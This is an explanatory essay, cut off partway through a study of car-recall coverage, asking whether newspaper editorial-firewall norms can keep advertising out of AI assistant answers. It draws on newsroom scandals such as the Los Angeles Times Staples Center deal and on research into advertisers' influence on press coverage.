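# Can editorial firewall norms keep advertising incentives out of AI assistant answers?

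## What is an editorial firewall, and why is it being asked of AI assistants?

Suppose someone asks a free AI assistant which mattress to buy, and the assistant recommends two or three. A mattress maker pays the assistant's owner to show an ad for a different mattress below the answer, labeled "Sponsored". The user can see that someone paid for the ad, but not whether the payment affected the recommendation.

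Newspaper readers have had the same worry for as long as newspapers have carried advertising. Newspapers responded with the editorial firewall, the rules, reporting lines and habits that stop advertising staff and advertisers from deciding editorial content. Editorial content means the articles, reviews and pictures that nobody paid the paper to run. Journalists more often call the firewall "the wall" or "the separation of church and state".

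OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT, its AI assistant, in the United States on 9 February 2026. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised "answer independence": "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Other AI companies' promises of this kind can be called by the same name. OpenAI calls the reply itself, as distinct from the ad, the "organic answer". For any assistant, this term can describe the part of the output that nobody has paid for.

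The promise is a response to a commercial problem. *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026) attributes the appeal of advertising to the enormous cost of running the most advanced models. Yet OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) acknowledges that people rely on ChatGPT for important and personal tasks, and that its value depends on their trust. A business that needs both advertisers' money and users' trust is in a similar position to a nineteenth-century newspaper publisher.

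### The parts of a newsroom firewall

In *What Journalists Really Believe About the Wall Between Edit and Business*, TIME's managing editor, Lily Rothman, cites an 1869 version of the newsroom rule, in which the critic Richard Grant White declared that no advertiser, however important, should be able to buy a way into the editorial columns. Cornia, Sehl and Nielsen (2018), in *‘We no longer live in a time of separation’*, trace the norm to the rise of the market-driven press earlier in the nineteenth century, when newspapers came to depend on markets instead of political forces. They describe the separation as both an ethical principle and an organisational solution. The distinction matters for AI companies because it takes longer to build the organisation than to announce the principle. In newsrooms, that organisation has had five main parts.

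Editors and salespeople have separate reporting lines. ASBPE (2025), an American society of business-press editors, gives editors the final say on content and sales staff the final say on ad sales. Sales staff can therefore ask for a kinder review but cannot order one. An editor may join a visit to an advertiser but should leave the room when the talk turns to advertising, and sales staff should not use job titles that sound editorial. The two reporting lines meet at the top. Rothman points out that Henry Luce of Time Inc., sometimes credited with the wall, was both editor and executive at the same time.

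The two sides also have separate staff, and contact between them is limited. According to the News Literacy Project's *News Lit Tips*, reporters and editors at outlets with the highest standards do not work directly with the advertising staff. *Ethical Journalism*, The New York Times' handbook for its journalists, bars those below the masthead (the most senior editors) from discussing with advertisers or the paper's ad staff what an ad or an article will contain, when either will run, or who will work on the article, unless the executive editor authorises it. But the departments may confer on layout and on the timing of special sections. Columbia Journalism Review reported that, around 2014, senior editors at the Times also introduced a cooling-off period before employees of the paper's advertising studio could work in the newsroom.

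Paid material carries a disclosure label, a word or mark showing that somebody paid for it. Labels are most needed for native advertising, which imitates the unpaid material around it and includes "sponsored content" and "advertorials." ASME (2015), the American magazine editors' society, recommends labels such as "Sponsor Content" and "Paid Post" for native advertising online. ASBPE rejects the label "advertorial" because the word confuses people. The New York Times, in its rules for advertisers, *Advertising Acceptability 2015* (2015), refused ads that include elements readers associate with its editorial matter. These measures protect readers from mistaking ads for articles, but they don't address articles that an advertiser has influenced, which carry no label. Similarly, a perfect label on the mattress ad doesn't show whether an advertiser influenced the recommendation above it.

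Journalists also have a professional duty to refuse. The Society of Professional Journalists asked them, in its *SPJ Code of Ethics* (2014), to deny advertisers favoured treatment, resist internal and external pressure, and expose unethical conduct, including their own employers'. Members approved a revised code in October 2026 and kept "Act Independently" among its four principles, according to SPJ Colorado Pro Chapter's *SPJ revises its Code of Ethics as journalism faces new challenges* (2026). The code is voluntary. ASBPE can do little more than disqualify a magazine from its awards or criticise it publicly, whereas the Times can dismiss a journalist who deliberately breaks its rules. Sanctions like these depend on somebody having to write the favourable article and being able to decline. No person writes an assistant's individual answers, so a comparable duty would have to fall on the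 engineers and managers who shape the model. They would be refusing a system-wide change affecting millions of answers that none of them will read.

The codes contain less about the public record, perhaps because print creates one automatically. Everyone who buys Tuesday's paper gets the same mattress review. A rival, a reader or a historian can compare it with the mattress ads in the same issue, or compare a year of reviews with a year of advertisers. The codes also call for public corrections, which ASBPE wants in a regular place near the front. An assistant writes a new reply for each user, who is often the only person to see it, so outsiders can't simply go to a library and compare its mattress advice with the company's list of advertisers.

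AI companies are borrowing a norm that journalists have followed inconsistently. Even with all five parts in place, the wall was never impenetrable in practice, as Cornia and colleagues observe. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *How invisible ads undermine journalism ethics* (2023) quotes the Times's statement that news and advertising are "strictly separate" and calls it "demonstrably false, both today and historically". In Rothman's informal survey of people in the industry, 86.1% had seen the relationship between business and editorial change over their careers, and some of them welcomed the closer contact.

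One newsroom rule barely carries over to AI assistants. ASME tells editors not to deliberately place coverage of a product next to an ad for it, and ASBPE generally agrees, though it exempts buyers' guides. OpenAI chooses ads partly by matching them to the topic of the conversation, so a question about mattresses can bring up a mattress ad. Shopping answers may be similar enough to buyers' guides for the exemption to cover them. But an assistant that sells ads this way cannot keep the two-way silence that the Times asks of its staff. Information has to pass from the conversation to the ad stack, the software that picks, prices and displays ads, so the firewall can only stop information from passing from the ad stack to the conversation.

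### What determines an assistant's answer

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that produces a reply one word or part of a word at a time by calculating what is likely to come next. The result depends on the model's training and on the text available to it at that moment.

In training, the company adjusts a vast set of numbers inside the model, first so that it predicts a huge amount of text, and then so that it produces the sort of reply the company prefers. When it replies, the model works from the system prompt, a set of instructions that the operator gives it before the user's message and that the user usually can't see. It also uses the conversation, sometimes with notes from earlier chats, and any web pages it retrieves.

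Money could influence the assistant's answers at each of these points. A company could train the model to favour replies that end in a purchase. *OpenAI’s New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, raises this worry about ChatGPT and adds that users cannot check for it without access to the training data or the fine-tuning (the later rounds of training). A cruder method is to add a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to speak well of a certain mattress, which might be enough. The ad stack could add the text of an ad to the conversation, so that the model processes it along with the user's question. A mattress maker could also pay for glowing reviews on websites that the assistant is likely to retrieve, without any money passing through the AI company.

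An employee who looks for an instruction in the system prompt can read it and object to it, whereas a preference learned in training is spread across the model's parameters and isn't written out anywhere. The newsroom's duty to refuse depends on people recognising what they are being asked to do, which may be much easier at an AI company when the request is for a prompt than when it is for a training method.

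### Direct and indirect influence

Direct influence is a payment or an advertiser's demand that changes a particular article or answer. An assignment editor told Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists, which counsels reporters on ethical problems, that the station's advertising sales department pressed editorial staff to create stories about advertisers and could veto anything the station wanted to broadcast about them. In an assistant, direct influence would occur if the mattress maker paid the company to add a line to the system prompt so that the maker's mattress came first in the reply.

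Indirect influence is a gradual change in content that comes from depending on advertising revenue, without any advertiser asking for it. For example, a local paper that depends on car dealers' ads might add a motoring page to attract more of them, but never assign a reporter to look into the dealers' repair charges. The editor might sincerely believe that nobody had interfered, since no dealer asked for either decision.

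An assistant could drift in a similar way. Companies commonly decide which version of a product to ship with a launch test, which compares two versions on randomly divided users. If an assistant's owner kept choosing the version that brought in more advertising revenue, then after a year the assistant might answer a question about morning back pain with mattress suggestions where it used to suggest stretching exercises. This could happen without any mattress maker asking for it or any engineer intending it. One of OpenAI's January pledges, not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, would remove one source of drift. A preference for versions that draw more ad clicks or more questions about shopping would be another source.

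Most of the newsroom rules above deal with direct influence, such as a sales manager vetoing a story, because an editor can forbid specific acts. No one can forbid a tendency to favor advertisers in the same way, and it may take many articles or answers before anyone notices it.

### What it would mean for the firewall to hold

A standard for AI assistants should cover both kinds of influence. The firewall holds if the organic answer is the same as it would have been had the company sold no ads.

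"The same" here refers to what an assistant tends to say across many replies. A model usually picks among likely next words partly by chance, so an assistant may recommend different mattresses to two people who ask in identical words. Suppose a thousand people put the mattress question to an assistant with no advertising business, and 300 of the replies recommend a certain brand. Roughly 300 in a thousand should still recommend it if the brand starts advertising, or if its rival does instead. The warnings and the degree of praise should match as well. If the advertiser happens to make the best mattress, the assistant should go on recommending it.

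Advertising also pays for computing power, which complicates comparing answers with and without ads. OpenAI argues that ads support a better free service. Without that income, a free user might get a weaker model, whose answers would differ for reasons unrelated to any sponsor. A fair comparison holds model quality fixed and removes only the influence of advertising.

Meeting the standard also would not be enough to make an answer good. OpenAI says both that ads do not influence answers and that it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. An assistant could satisfy the first claim and fail the second, for instance if the pages it retrieved were full of reviews that mattress makers had bought. Those reviews would mislead an assistant with no ads just as badly, so a firewall between a company's ad business and its model would not protect the mattress buyer from them.

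It is harder to find out what the assistant would have answered without advertising. Someone with access to the system could ask the same question many times with advertising on and many times with it off, then compare the replies. If the company had been adding a sponsor's line to the system prompt, and switching off advertising removed that line, the two sets of replies would differ. A bias from training would not show up, because the same biased model would produce both sets. Detecting it would require the model the company would have trained had it never sold advertising, which does not exist. The nearest substitute is a version from before the ads began, but that will differ from the current model in many other ways.

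## Where did the newsroom firewall break?

American publishers endorsed the firewall well before most of them practiced it. Richard Grant White wrote the rule down in 1869, but Merritt (2005), in *Breaching the wall*, describes the publishers of that century as untroubled by it. Merritt, a retired newspaper editor, thinks strict separation took hold only around the Great Depression, when wealthy owners such as John S. Knight and Henry Luce declared their independence from their business offices. The Chicago Tribune's building had separate elevators for journalists and business staff. Merritt isn't sure why the idea caught on then, but suspects that money had something to do with it. If so, publishers adopted strict separation as they came to depend on advertising, which supplied less than half of newspapers' revenue in the nineteenth century, up to two-thirds by the 1920s and about 80 percent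 by 2005.

The Society of Professional Journalists and the American Society of Magazine Editors both state the firewall norm in their codes. But neither can stop a publisher from signing a contract, which is how the best-known American breach began.

### Deals made above the editors

The Los Angeles Times was in financial trouble in 1995, when its parent company, Times Mirror, put Mark Willes in charge. Willes came from General Mills, the cereal maker, and had never worked at a newspaper. He promised to "use a bazooka, if necessary" on the wall between news and business. He gave sections of the paper general managers to find readers and advertising while the editors handled the journalism. Kathryn Downing, who had run legal publishing companies, became the paper's president in 1998 and its publisher in 1999.

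In December 1998 the Los Angeles Times became a "founding partner" of Staples Center, a sports arena under construction in downtown Los Angeles. David Shaw, the newspaper's media critic, later pieced together the terms in the paper's *Crossing the Line* (1999). The arena was asking founding partners for $2 million to $3 million a year, more than the newspaper would spend, but accepted about $1.6 million a year for five years. Half was cash, $500,000 was advertising space, and the two sides expected profits from joint projects to cover the remaining $300,000 or so. The contract gave a special section of the newspaper as an example of a joint project. The first was the Sunday magazine of 10 October 1999. The newsroom filled its 168 pages with material about the arena, which was to get half the advertising profit.

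The business side discussed the arrangement openly for most of 1999. Downing said she deliberately kept it from the paper's editor, Michael Parks, because nobody could doubt the independence of journalists who did not know about the money. Shaw thought it more likely that she saw nothing worth mentioning. Business colleagues remember the profit-sharing coming up at a March meeting that two managing editors attended, but both editors insist they heard nothing about it. One of them, John Lindsay, remembers receiving the contract but did not look at it. He told Parks that the paper should not produce an editorial section about a business partner, but Parks considered the arena important to the revival of downtown and overruled him. Parks never read the contract either, even after the scandal, and told Shaw that the business side did not read the newsroom's stories.

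Because Parks was following the logic of the firewall, no editor was in a position to object to the profit-sharing. Willes concluded that the two sides should have talked more. Editors elsewhere partly agreed, telling Shaw that good communication would have prevented such a deal at their papers. Shaw blamed Willes. In a 2004 interview that Merritt quotes, he doubted that the advertising department would have thought of the idea without the pressure for new kinds of revenue. The two explanations are compatible, since Willes's campaign made the deal conceivable and the journalists' old habit of ignoring contracts kept them from discovering it.

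The journalists' ignorance does not seem to have protected their work, because the magazine did not read like the rest of the paper. LA Weekly considered the magazine a puff piece. A short profile of the developer Ed Roski left out the millions he had made from controversial redevelopment deals, and the one article to question whether arenas revive cities used examples only from other cities. Nobody had to give reporters orders, because the choice of subject had settled much of the tone before they began writing. Some business managers favoured a special issue because an earlier one, on the Getty Center museum, had attracted plenty of advertising. A sports editor also sent the sales staff a list of more than 20 planned stories with the reporters' names, which most editors would have refused to do.

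Parks thinks he learned of the profit-sharing in mid-September, before the printers had run most of the magazine. He told Downing it was unacceptable, but they neither stopped the presses nor told readers. The Los Angeles Business Journal reported the deal the day after publication, and Salon (1999) credits an alternative weekly, New Times Los Angeles, with publicising it. Most of the newsroom found out only from The New York Times, more than two weeks after the magazine appeared. More than 300 journalists then signed a petition demanding an apology, and Downing apologised. Parks told a managers' meeting that he saw nothing more to discover, and on the same day 40 of his staff signed a letter demanding a full investigation.

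According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Business Deal Done*, Shaw and his editor, a retired managing editor, worked for six weeks and interviewed more than 125 people. The paper's editor, publisher and chief executive could not read any of the report before publication. OC Weekly still thought Shaw had gone easy on his employers, for example by accepting their refusal to release the exact terms of the contract.

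Downing promised a written policy on editorial independence. The Los Angeles Times' *Otis Chandler Assails Times' Top Executives Amid Controversy* reports that Chandler, a revered former publisher, publicly blamed the breakdown of the wall. Within months the Tribune Company had bought Times Mirror and replaced both Parks and Downing, according to the American Journalism Review's *Heading for L.A* (2000). The new editor, John Carroll, rebuilt the wall so thoroughly that the paper's car critic, Dan Neil, said he was forbidden to talk to anyone in advertising. But of the 60 publishers who answered a trade magazine's poll that Shaw cites, 51% found the profit-sharing acceptable. The sample was small and mostly from small papers, and none of the publishers of papers selling more than 500,000 copies agreed.

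Ten years later, The Washington Post was losing money, and in May 2009 it hired Charles Pelton to build a conference and events business. Alexander (2009), the Post's ombudsman, who examined the paper's conduct on behalf of its readers, reconstructed what followed in *The Stumbles That Led to an Ethics Blunder*. The Post planned 11 dinners, or "salons", at the home of its publisher, Katharine Weymouth. A sponsor would pay up to $25,000 to sit down with officials, members of Congress and the Post's own journalists. The sales flier described the evening as "Spirited? Yes. Confrontational? No.", according to Allen's *Washington Post Offers To Sell Access*.

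A sponsor from the health-care industry would have paid for several hours with the paper's health-care staff, not for an article. The dinners were to be off the record, which under the Post's stylebook meant that the journalists could not publish what they heard or use it in further reporting.

The editors knew much more than their counterparts in Los Angeles. Three days after starting work, Pelton emailed the plan to Weymouth and to Marcus Brauchli, the executive editor, saying he wanted the newsroom to be comfortable with it. Brauchli forwarded the email to three senior editors within the hour. One of them endorsed the concept but disliked the use of Weymouth's home and advised against promising that reporters would attend. In June about 200 managers heard a brief description of the plan at the end of a two-hour meeting. The plan collapsed on 2 July, when Politico published the flier, which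 it got from a health-care lobbyist who thought it was a conflict of interest for the paper to charge for access to its staff.

The Post cancelled the salons before holding any, and Pelton resigned, as Editor & Publisher's *Architect of Controversial Washington Post Salons Resigns* reported. Brauchli and Weymouth accepted responsibility, though both said they had not seen the flier in advance. Several reporters who interviewed Brauchli came away believing he had not known the dinners were being promoted as off the record. But in a letter to Pelton that September, he wrote that he had known, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *‘Salon’ Saga Continues at the Post* (2009).

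Better-informed editors might have stopped the deal at the Los Angeles Times, but the Post's editors knew about the salon plan and went along with it. Their own boss had helped shape the plan, so they would have had to object to the two people who had already approved it. Readers also did little to penalize the paper. When Alexander wrote, ten days after the story broke, only two had cited the salons when cancelling a subscription, and about 50 had written critical letters, half the usual number for a controversial topic.

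### Advertisers' demands

Advertisers can also apply pressure directly by withdrawing their advertising. Merritt recalls dozens of actual or threatened boycotts by car dealers in the early 1990s, and dozens of publishers who apologised for their newsrooms' work. In one case, dealers withheld about $1 million of advertising from the San Jose Mercury News over a month after the paper showed readers how to analyse a dealer's factory invoice so that they could bargain better. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition and consumer law, declared that boycott an illegal conspiracy. Organised boycotts then declined, although individual dealers could still decide to advertise elsewhere.

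In April 2015 the gossip site Gawker noticed that two posts had vanished from BuzzFeed, an ad-funded news and entertainment website. One criticised the board game Monopoly and the other an advertising campaign for Dove soap, and the makers of both products advertised on BuzzFeed. Ben Smith, BuzzFeed's editor-in-chief, restored the posts and admitted that he had been wrong to delete them, but denied that advertisers had influenced the deletions, according to Mediaite's *BuzzFeed’s Ben Smith Admits He ‘Inappropriately’ Deleted Posts* (2015). He said the dispute was about the place of personal opinion on the site. The writer of the Dove post later resigned, Columbia Journalism Review reported.

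Smith then ordered a review of earlier deletions. An editor and seven reporters spoke to more than 100 current and former employees, according to the memo that Gawker obtained and printed in *BuzzFeed Deleted Posts Under Pressure from Its Own Business Department* (2015). They found 1,112 posts deleted since January 2012. WGBH's *BuzzFeed Deleted Stories After Complaints From Advertisers* (2015) attributes 263 of the deletions to technical errors, 100 to editorial decisions, 65 to copyright problems and 3 to complaints from advertisers. The three complaints involved Microsoft, Pepsi and Axe, a Unilever brand. BuzzFeed responded with a rule that staff who moved from the business side to editorial could not write about brands they had worked with in the previous six months, according to Marketing Dive.

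Three posts are about a quarter of one percent of the 1,112, but most of the 1,112 were deleted for reasons unrelated to independence, and three looks less negligible beside the 100 editorial decisions. The sorting also relied on people's accounts of why they or their colleagues had deleted something. Smith described the Dove deletion as an editorial decision, and the review might well have classified it that way if it had covered that period. CNNMoney's *BuzzFeed admits it bowed to business pressure by deleting posts* (2015) explains that the review stopped at the new standards guide of January 2015. A count of deletions also can't include posts that writers decided not to write.

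Peter Oborne's complaint against the Daily Telegraph in London was about articles of that last sort. Oborne, the paper's chief political commentator, explained his resignation in a February 2015 article for the website openDemocracy, accusing the Telegraph of playing down news about HSBC to keep the bank's advertising. He wrote that HSBC had suspended its advertising after the paper investigated accounts at the bank's Jersey branch, and took about a year to come back. He said the paper discouraged critical stories about the bank from early 2013, and that a former executive had described HSBC to him as "the advertiser you literally cannot afford to offend".

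Oborne had meant to leave quietly, but he changed his mind when newspapers around the world reported on leaked files from HSBC's Swiss private bank and the Telegraph gave the story a few paragraphs. The Telegraph rejected his accusations and defended its coverage, but said it would draw up guidelines on how its editorial and commercial staff should work together. His evidence was the thin coverage, which anyone could check, and unverifiable claims from unnamed insiders. He did not produce an instruction from HSBC to drop a particular story. If he was right, the bank hardly needed to give one, because executives had already seen what a critical article could cost the paper.

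### Advertising disguised as articles

On 14 January 2013 The Atlantic, an American magazine, published an admiring online article about the Church of Scientology and its leader. The church had paid for it, and The Atlantic had labeled it as sponsor content. Within hours journalists, including some of The Atlantic's own staff, were mocking it on social media. The magazine also removed critical comments from readers. It took the article down after about 11 hours and issued a statement, which Poynter (2013) printed, that began "We screwed up".

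In a memo to staff that Poynter also published, the magazine's president, Scott Havens, said the label had been correct. But he said the magazine had failed to work with the advertiser on a piece that suited The Atlantic, had not thought about comments, and had no clear rules for digital advertising. Two weeks later, The Atlantic issued rules requiring such material to carry a prominent "SPONSOR CONTENT" label and a statement that its editorial staff had not written it. The magazine would refuse anything that undermined its intellectual integrity, and sponsors would have no part in moderating comments. Poynter praised the rules but noted that they named no independent person with the power to turn an ad down.

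Journalists could not agree on what The Atlantic had done wrong. The New Republic's *The Atlantic's Scientology Ad* suggested that only the advertiser was unusual. Respectable publications already ran labeled advertorials, and few people had complained until one of them praised a widely ridiculed church. Publishers could also argue that the format was honest, because the label told readers who was paying, and that they needed the money. Havens presented the affair as a mistake made while trying something new, and the magazine remained committed to the format.

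Columbia Journalism Review's *Native ads' existential problem* (2013) took the opposite view, that the trouble might lie with native advertising in general, at least in journalism, rather than with this ad or this church. The media critic Jack Shafer, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Atlantic Scientology Advertorial*, held a position in between. He thought a magazine could take the church's money in good conscience, but he objected to copy that imitates editorial work so that naïve readers will mistake it for the real thing. Specialists disagreed about whether this ad had done so. Knight Science Journalism cites a Slate writer who thought the yellow-highlighted label clearly marked the ad as advertising, and a science journalist who thought the ad "absolutely looked editorial".

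The dispute is about what the advertiser is paying for. Shaw had described the bargain in 1999, when the arena's president was considering an advertorial: the label makes the content less credible, but the advertiser controls every word. On that view, a labeled advertorial is just a long ad, and an honest publisher can sell one. The critics suspect that advertisers are also paying for credibility, hoping readers will overlook or forget the label. Merritt puts their argument in commercial terms, saying that if a newspaper has to offer more than the space itself, the space is overpriced and the paper must be using its reputation to make up the difference.

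Native ads attract more readers than banners do, but that doesn't settle the dispute. People might click on them because they are more interesting, or because they look like news. The publishers' argument holds only to the extent that readers notice and understand the label. It is weakest when the advertiser insists on the magazine's typeface and layout, since a plain design would carry the same information.

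### Ad slots that outsiders fill

The Atlantic knew who its advertiser was, but many news sites now hand part of the page to an ad network, a company that automatically fills the space with ads from its own customers. The "recommended" links beneath an article often come from these networks. A reader who clicks on one may land on an advertorial hosted elsewhere that nobody at the newspaper has seen.

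Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Paid to Look Like Truth*, measured how often this happens. They repeatedly visited 450 news sites from around the world between October 2024 and February 2025, from two places in the European Union and one in the United States. On each visit they loaded the front page and five other pages, and recorded the ads. They then followed about 186,000 distinct ad links to look for what they call problematic advertorials. These pages had the typical features of an advertorial, such as fake reader comments or a legal disclaimer, and were on domains that security services considered suspicious.

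From each location, between 34.7% and 36.6% of the sites served at least one ad that led to such a page. The Guardian, Euronews and CNN were among them. Taboola served about 64% of these ads and Outbrain about 31%, and networks belonging to Google and Microsoft also served some. Health products were the most common subject, at 44.5%. Most of the pages had a disclaimer saying they were advertising, but the typical disclaimer was 96% of the way down the page, and 42% of disclaimers had too little contrast with the background to meet the usual accessibility standard.

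The true share for these 450 sites is probably higher. When Papadogiannakis and colleagues checked their method by hand on 731 pages, every page it flagged was a problematic advertorial, but it missed four in ten of the problematic advertorials. The one-in-three figure may not hold for the world's press, because the list is not a random sample but a mix of each country's most popular news sites and others that were rising or falling quickly. The measurement also leaves out the sponsored articles that newspapers publish on their own pages, such as The Atlantic's.

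A newspaper in this position may have kept every rule about its reporters, with no advertiser speaking to an editor or altering the article at the top of the page. Readers still see a fake article about a miracle supplement under the newspaper's name. Papadogiannakis and colleagues point out that publishers often cannot fully control which ads appear. That is true once publishers have signed with an ad network, which they chose to do.

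### Who objected, and when

Most people who had an early chance to act on their professional duty to refuse did not take it. At the Los Angeles Times, several editors and even some reporters heard about the profit-sharing before the magazine came out, some more than three weeks before. None proposed destroying the copies or telling readers. The advertising chief, who had worked in newspapers for more than 20 years, had known since March and complained only that the deal would lose money. He could not explain to Shaw why the deal had not seemed wrong to him.

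The head of The Washington Post's investigative unit thought the salons sounded "a little dodgy", but other publications had held similar events and he assumed somebody would work out the details. Others told Alexander much the same. Brauchli said that a certain complacency sets in once the publisher and the editor both seem to have approved an idea. At The Atlantic, Havens told staff after the scandal that they "most certainly should not" attack the organisation in the press or on social media, though he invited them to bring their concerns to him.

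Staff had much more effect once a story was public. The petition and the letter in Los Angeles led to Shaw's inquiry, somebody gave Gawker the BuzzFeed memo, and Oborne wrote his own exposé. Staff who resisted often suffered for it. Neil, the car critic, had earlier worked for The News & Observer in Raleigh, North Carolina, which moved him from the newsroom to the classified advertising department. When local dealers tired of his reviews, the paper ordered him to show them to the advertising manager before publication, and fired him when he refused.

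The lobbyist in Washington could hand over a flier, and Gawker could point to two missing web pages. Oborne's only evidence was stories he thought were too short, and the Telegraph never accepted his explanation for them. If an assistant mentioned a sponsor's faults a little less often, outsiders would have evidence more like Oborne's.

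## How much did advertisers change what was printed?

Scandals become public when somebody leaks a memo or notices a missing web page, so they reveal little about how often advertisers influence the press. To measure that, researchers have collected thousands of articles, worked out which companies advertised where, and compared how publications treated advertisers and other companies. The comparison is difficult because researchers can't observe what a publication would have printed without the advertising.

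In *Cigarette advertising and magazine coverage of the hazards of smoking*, Warner, Goldenhar and McLaughlin (1992) compared coverage in 99 American magazines with and without cigarette ads, over 25 years between 1959 and 1986. In any one year, a magazine without cigarette ads had an 11.9% chance of covering the dangers of smoking, against 8.3% for a magazine with them. After they allowed for other influences on coverage, that difference could have been due to chance. Among women's magazines the gap was wider, 11.7% against 5.0%, and unlikely to be due to chance.

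The clearest result was that magazines more dependent on cigarette advertising were less likely to cover the risks of smoking. On average, the magazines earned 6% of their advertising revenue from cigarettes. A magazine at that level was 38% less likely to cover the risks in a given year than one with no cigarette ads, with a margin of error from 18% to 55%. But tobacco companies chose where to advertise, and they may have preferred magazines whose readers smoked or whose editors had never taken much interest in health. Those magazines might have ignored the subject even without the ads.

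### Advertisers choose where to advertise

Reverse causation is a problem for every study of the subject. Advertising might soften coverage, but friendly coverage might also attract advertising, or something else might produce both. In *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz (2005) imagine that General Motors advertises more than Toyota in a magazine called Muscle Cars and gets better reviews there. The editors might just like muscle cars, and General Motors might advertise there to reach readers who like them too. Something similar happened at Consumer Reports, which accepts no advertising. The mutual funds it recommended came from companies that advertised more than average elsewhere, and a researcher who looked only at that correlation could have wrongly concluded that the companies had bought the recommendations.

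Reuter and Zitzewitz studied mutual funds, which pool many people's savings and invest them, because a fund's quality is unusually easy to measure. Its fees and past returns are public, and its later returns show whether recommending it was a good idea. They examined funds mentioned between 1997 and 2002 in three personal finance magazines, Money, Kiplinger's Personal Finance and SmartMoney, and in one column from each of The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal. In 1996, editors at all three magazines had said that advertisers did not influence what they published.

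In an average year, 83.8% of the companies that spent more than $1 million on advertising in Money had at least one fund on its annual list of 100 recommendations, compared with 7.2% of companies that spent nothing there. But heavy advertisers also tend to run more funds, which gives them more chances to make the list. An individual fund had a 3.0% chance of making the list if its company was a heavy advertiser and a 1.3% chance if its company did not advertise. Even that gap might exist because better funds advertise more.

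Reuter and Zitzewitz therefore estimated an equation that, in simplified form, looks like this:

chance of a mention = γ × (the company's advertising in this publication over the past year) + β × (other facts about the fund and its company) + (a baseline for that type of fund in that month)

The other facts include fees, past returns, size, ratings from the research firm Morningstar, and the company's total spending on advertising. If a publication ignores who advertises in it, γ should be about zero, but it was positive for recommendations in all three magazines. An extra $1 million of advertising in Money raised the chance of a recommendation for each of the company's funds by 0.2 percentage points, from a typical 0.5%. The same amount doubled the chance in SmartMoney and slightly more than doubled it in Kiplinger's, though the typical chance was lower in both.

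They then used the equation to predict each magazine's picks with and without the effect of advertising. The last column of this table gives the share of picks that differed.

| Publication | Fund advertising per year | Share of the publication's advertising revenue | Picks that advertising changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiplinger's | $12.2 million | 28% | 23% |
| SmartMoney | $8.7 million | 16% | 22% |
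| Money | $22.1 million | 15% | 8.5% |
| The Wall Street Journal | $48.5 million | 3.8% | No effect found |
| The New York Times | $14.0 million | 1.1% | No effect found |

On this estimate, eight or nine of the 100 funds on Money's list were there because of advertising.

Three findings count against reverse causation as the explanation. Taking account of each fund's later returns hardly weakened the link, though it should have if advertising merely marked out good funds. Kiplinger's and SmartMoney printed more praise of the funds advertised in their pages but no more criticism, though both should have increased if readers just wanted to hear about those funds. Companies that started advertising in Money in the six months before the annual list were also more likely to appear on it than companies that did not.

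Reuter and Zitzewitz also predicted a company's advertising in one magazine from its advertising in the other two, to remove the effect of anything peculiar to that magazine's readers. The results were similar, although this method would not help if a company appealed to the readers of all three. They accept that they cannot rule out other explanations unless advertising varies for reasons unrelated to the funds. They still think advertisers' influence is the most likely explanation, and their checks are persuasive.

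The favouritism seems to have cost readers little, because the funds that advertising put on the lists later performed about as well as those it kept off. But the magazines' picks in general did no better than the average fund. Kiplinger's and SmartMoney would have done better by recommending the funds with the lowest fees. But those funds seldom change, which makes for dull articles, and readers who cared about fees would respond less to ads for expensive funds. A former fund reporter, writing anonymously in Fortune, admitted to recommending exciting funds at work while privately investing in "sensible index funds."

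Reuter and Zitzewitz concede that if the magazines neglected fees partly because of their advertisers, the harm to readers was greater than they estimated. This influence would be indirect, and γ cannot measure it because the equation compares advertisers' funds with other funds in the same magazine. A general habit of ignoring fees would favour every expensive fund, whether or not its company advertised there.

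### Local companies and car recalls

In June 2004 May Department Stores, a St. Louis company, announced that it would buy the Marshall Field's chain. The St. Louis Post-Dispatch and The Wall Street Journal both reported the news accurately but opened their reports differently. The Post-Dispatch began with the chief executive's high hopes and his description of "a banner day for May", while the Journal noted in its first paragraph that the price was well above anything analysts had predicted.

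Gurun and Butler (2012) use this example to introduce *Don't Believe the Hype*, a study of more than 330,000 news reports from 2002 to 2006 in eight local American newspapers, The Wall Street Journal and the Dow Jones newswire. They counted the negative words in the opening paragraphs, using a dictionary of 2,337 such words from financial writing. They then compared how different outlets wrote about the same company in the same month, allowing for each outlet's usual tone. For companies within 100 miles, local papers used about 0.5 fewer negative words per 100 words, compared with an average of about 1.7. The gap does not appear in the plain averages, so the finding depends on these adjustments.

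Gurun and Butler found that local papers gave gentler coverage to local companies that spent more on newspaper advertising. They found little support for two innocent explanations, that a paper's readers may work at the company or that its reporters may be too busy to do more than rewrite press releases. Companies with more employees got harsher coverage, if anything, and companies with hard-to-read financial reports did not get gentler treatment.

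Because companies may advertise more when they have good news, Gurun and Butler also predicted each company's advertising from what the rest of its industry spent. A retailer tends to buy more newspaper space in years when other retailers do, whatever is happening in its own business. With this method, the estimated effect of local advertising more than tripled, while the effect of advertising in national papers became too small to distinguish from zero. The method fails if papers flatter a whole industry in the hope of selling it ads, a possibility Gurun and Butler acknowledge but consider less likely. Their data also include only each company's total spending on local newspapers, so they could not match a favorable article to a payment to the same paper.

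Craigslist, a website for classified ads, opened in Pittsburgh and St. Louis in October 2003 and competed with the local papers for small ads from individuals and employers. The companies in the news were the same as before, but the papers presumably needed their corporate advertisers more. Afterwards, the link between a company's local advertising and gentle coverage grew stronger at the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and the St. Louis Post-Dispatch, especially for companies headquartered nearby. This test covers only two newspapers, so something else that changed around the same time could have contributed.

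Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021), in *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, studied coverage of car safety recalls because readers and advertisers want opposite things from it. Some readers may enjoy flattering news about a local employer, but few car owners want to miss the news that their brakes might fail. The data cover recalls by the nine largest carmakers in the US market between 2000 and 2014, and more than 13,600 articles about them in 115 daily newspapers, according to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the research, *Newspapers report on car safety recalls less when manufacturers advertise more* (2020).

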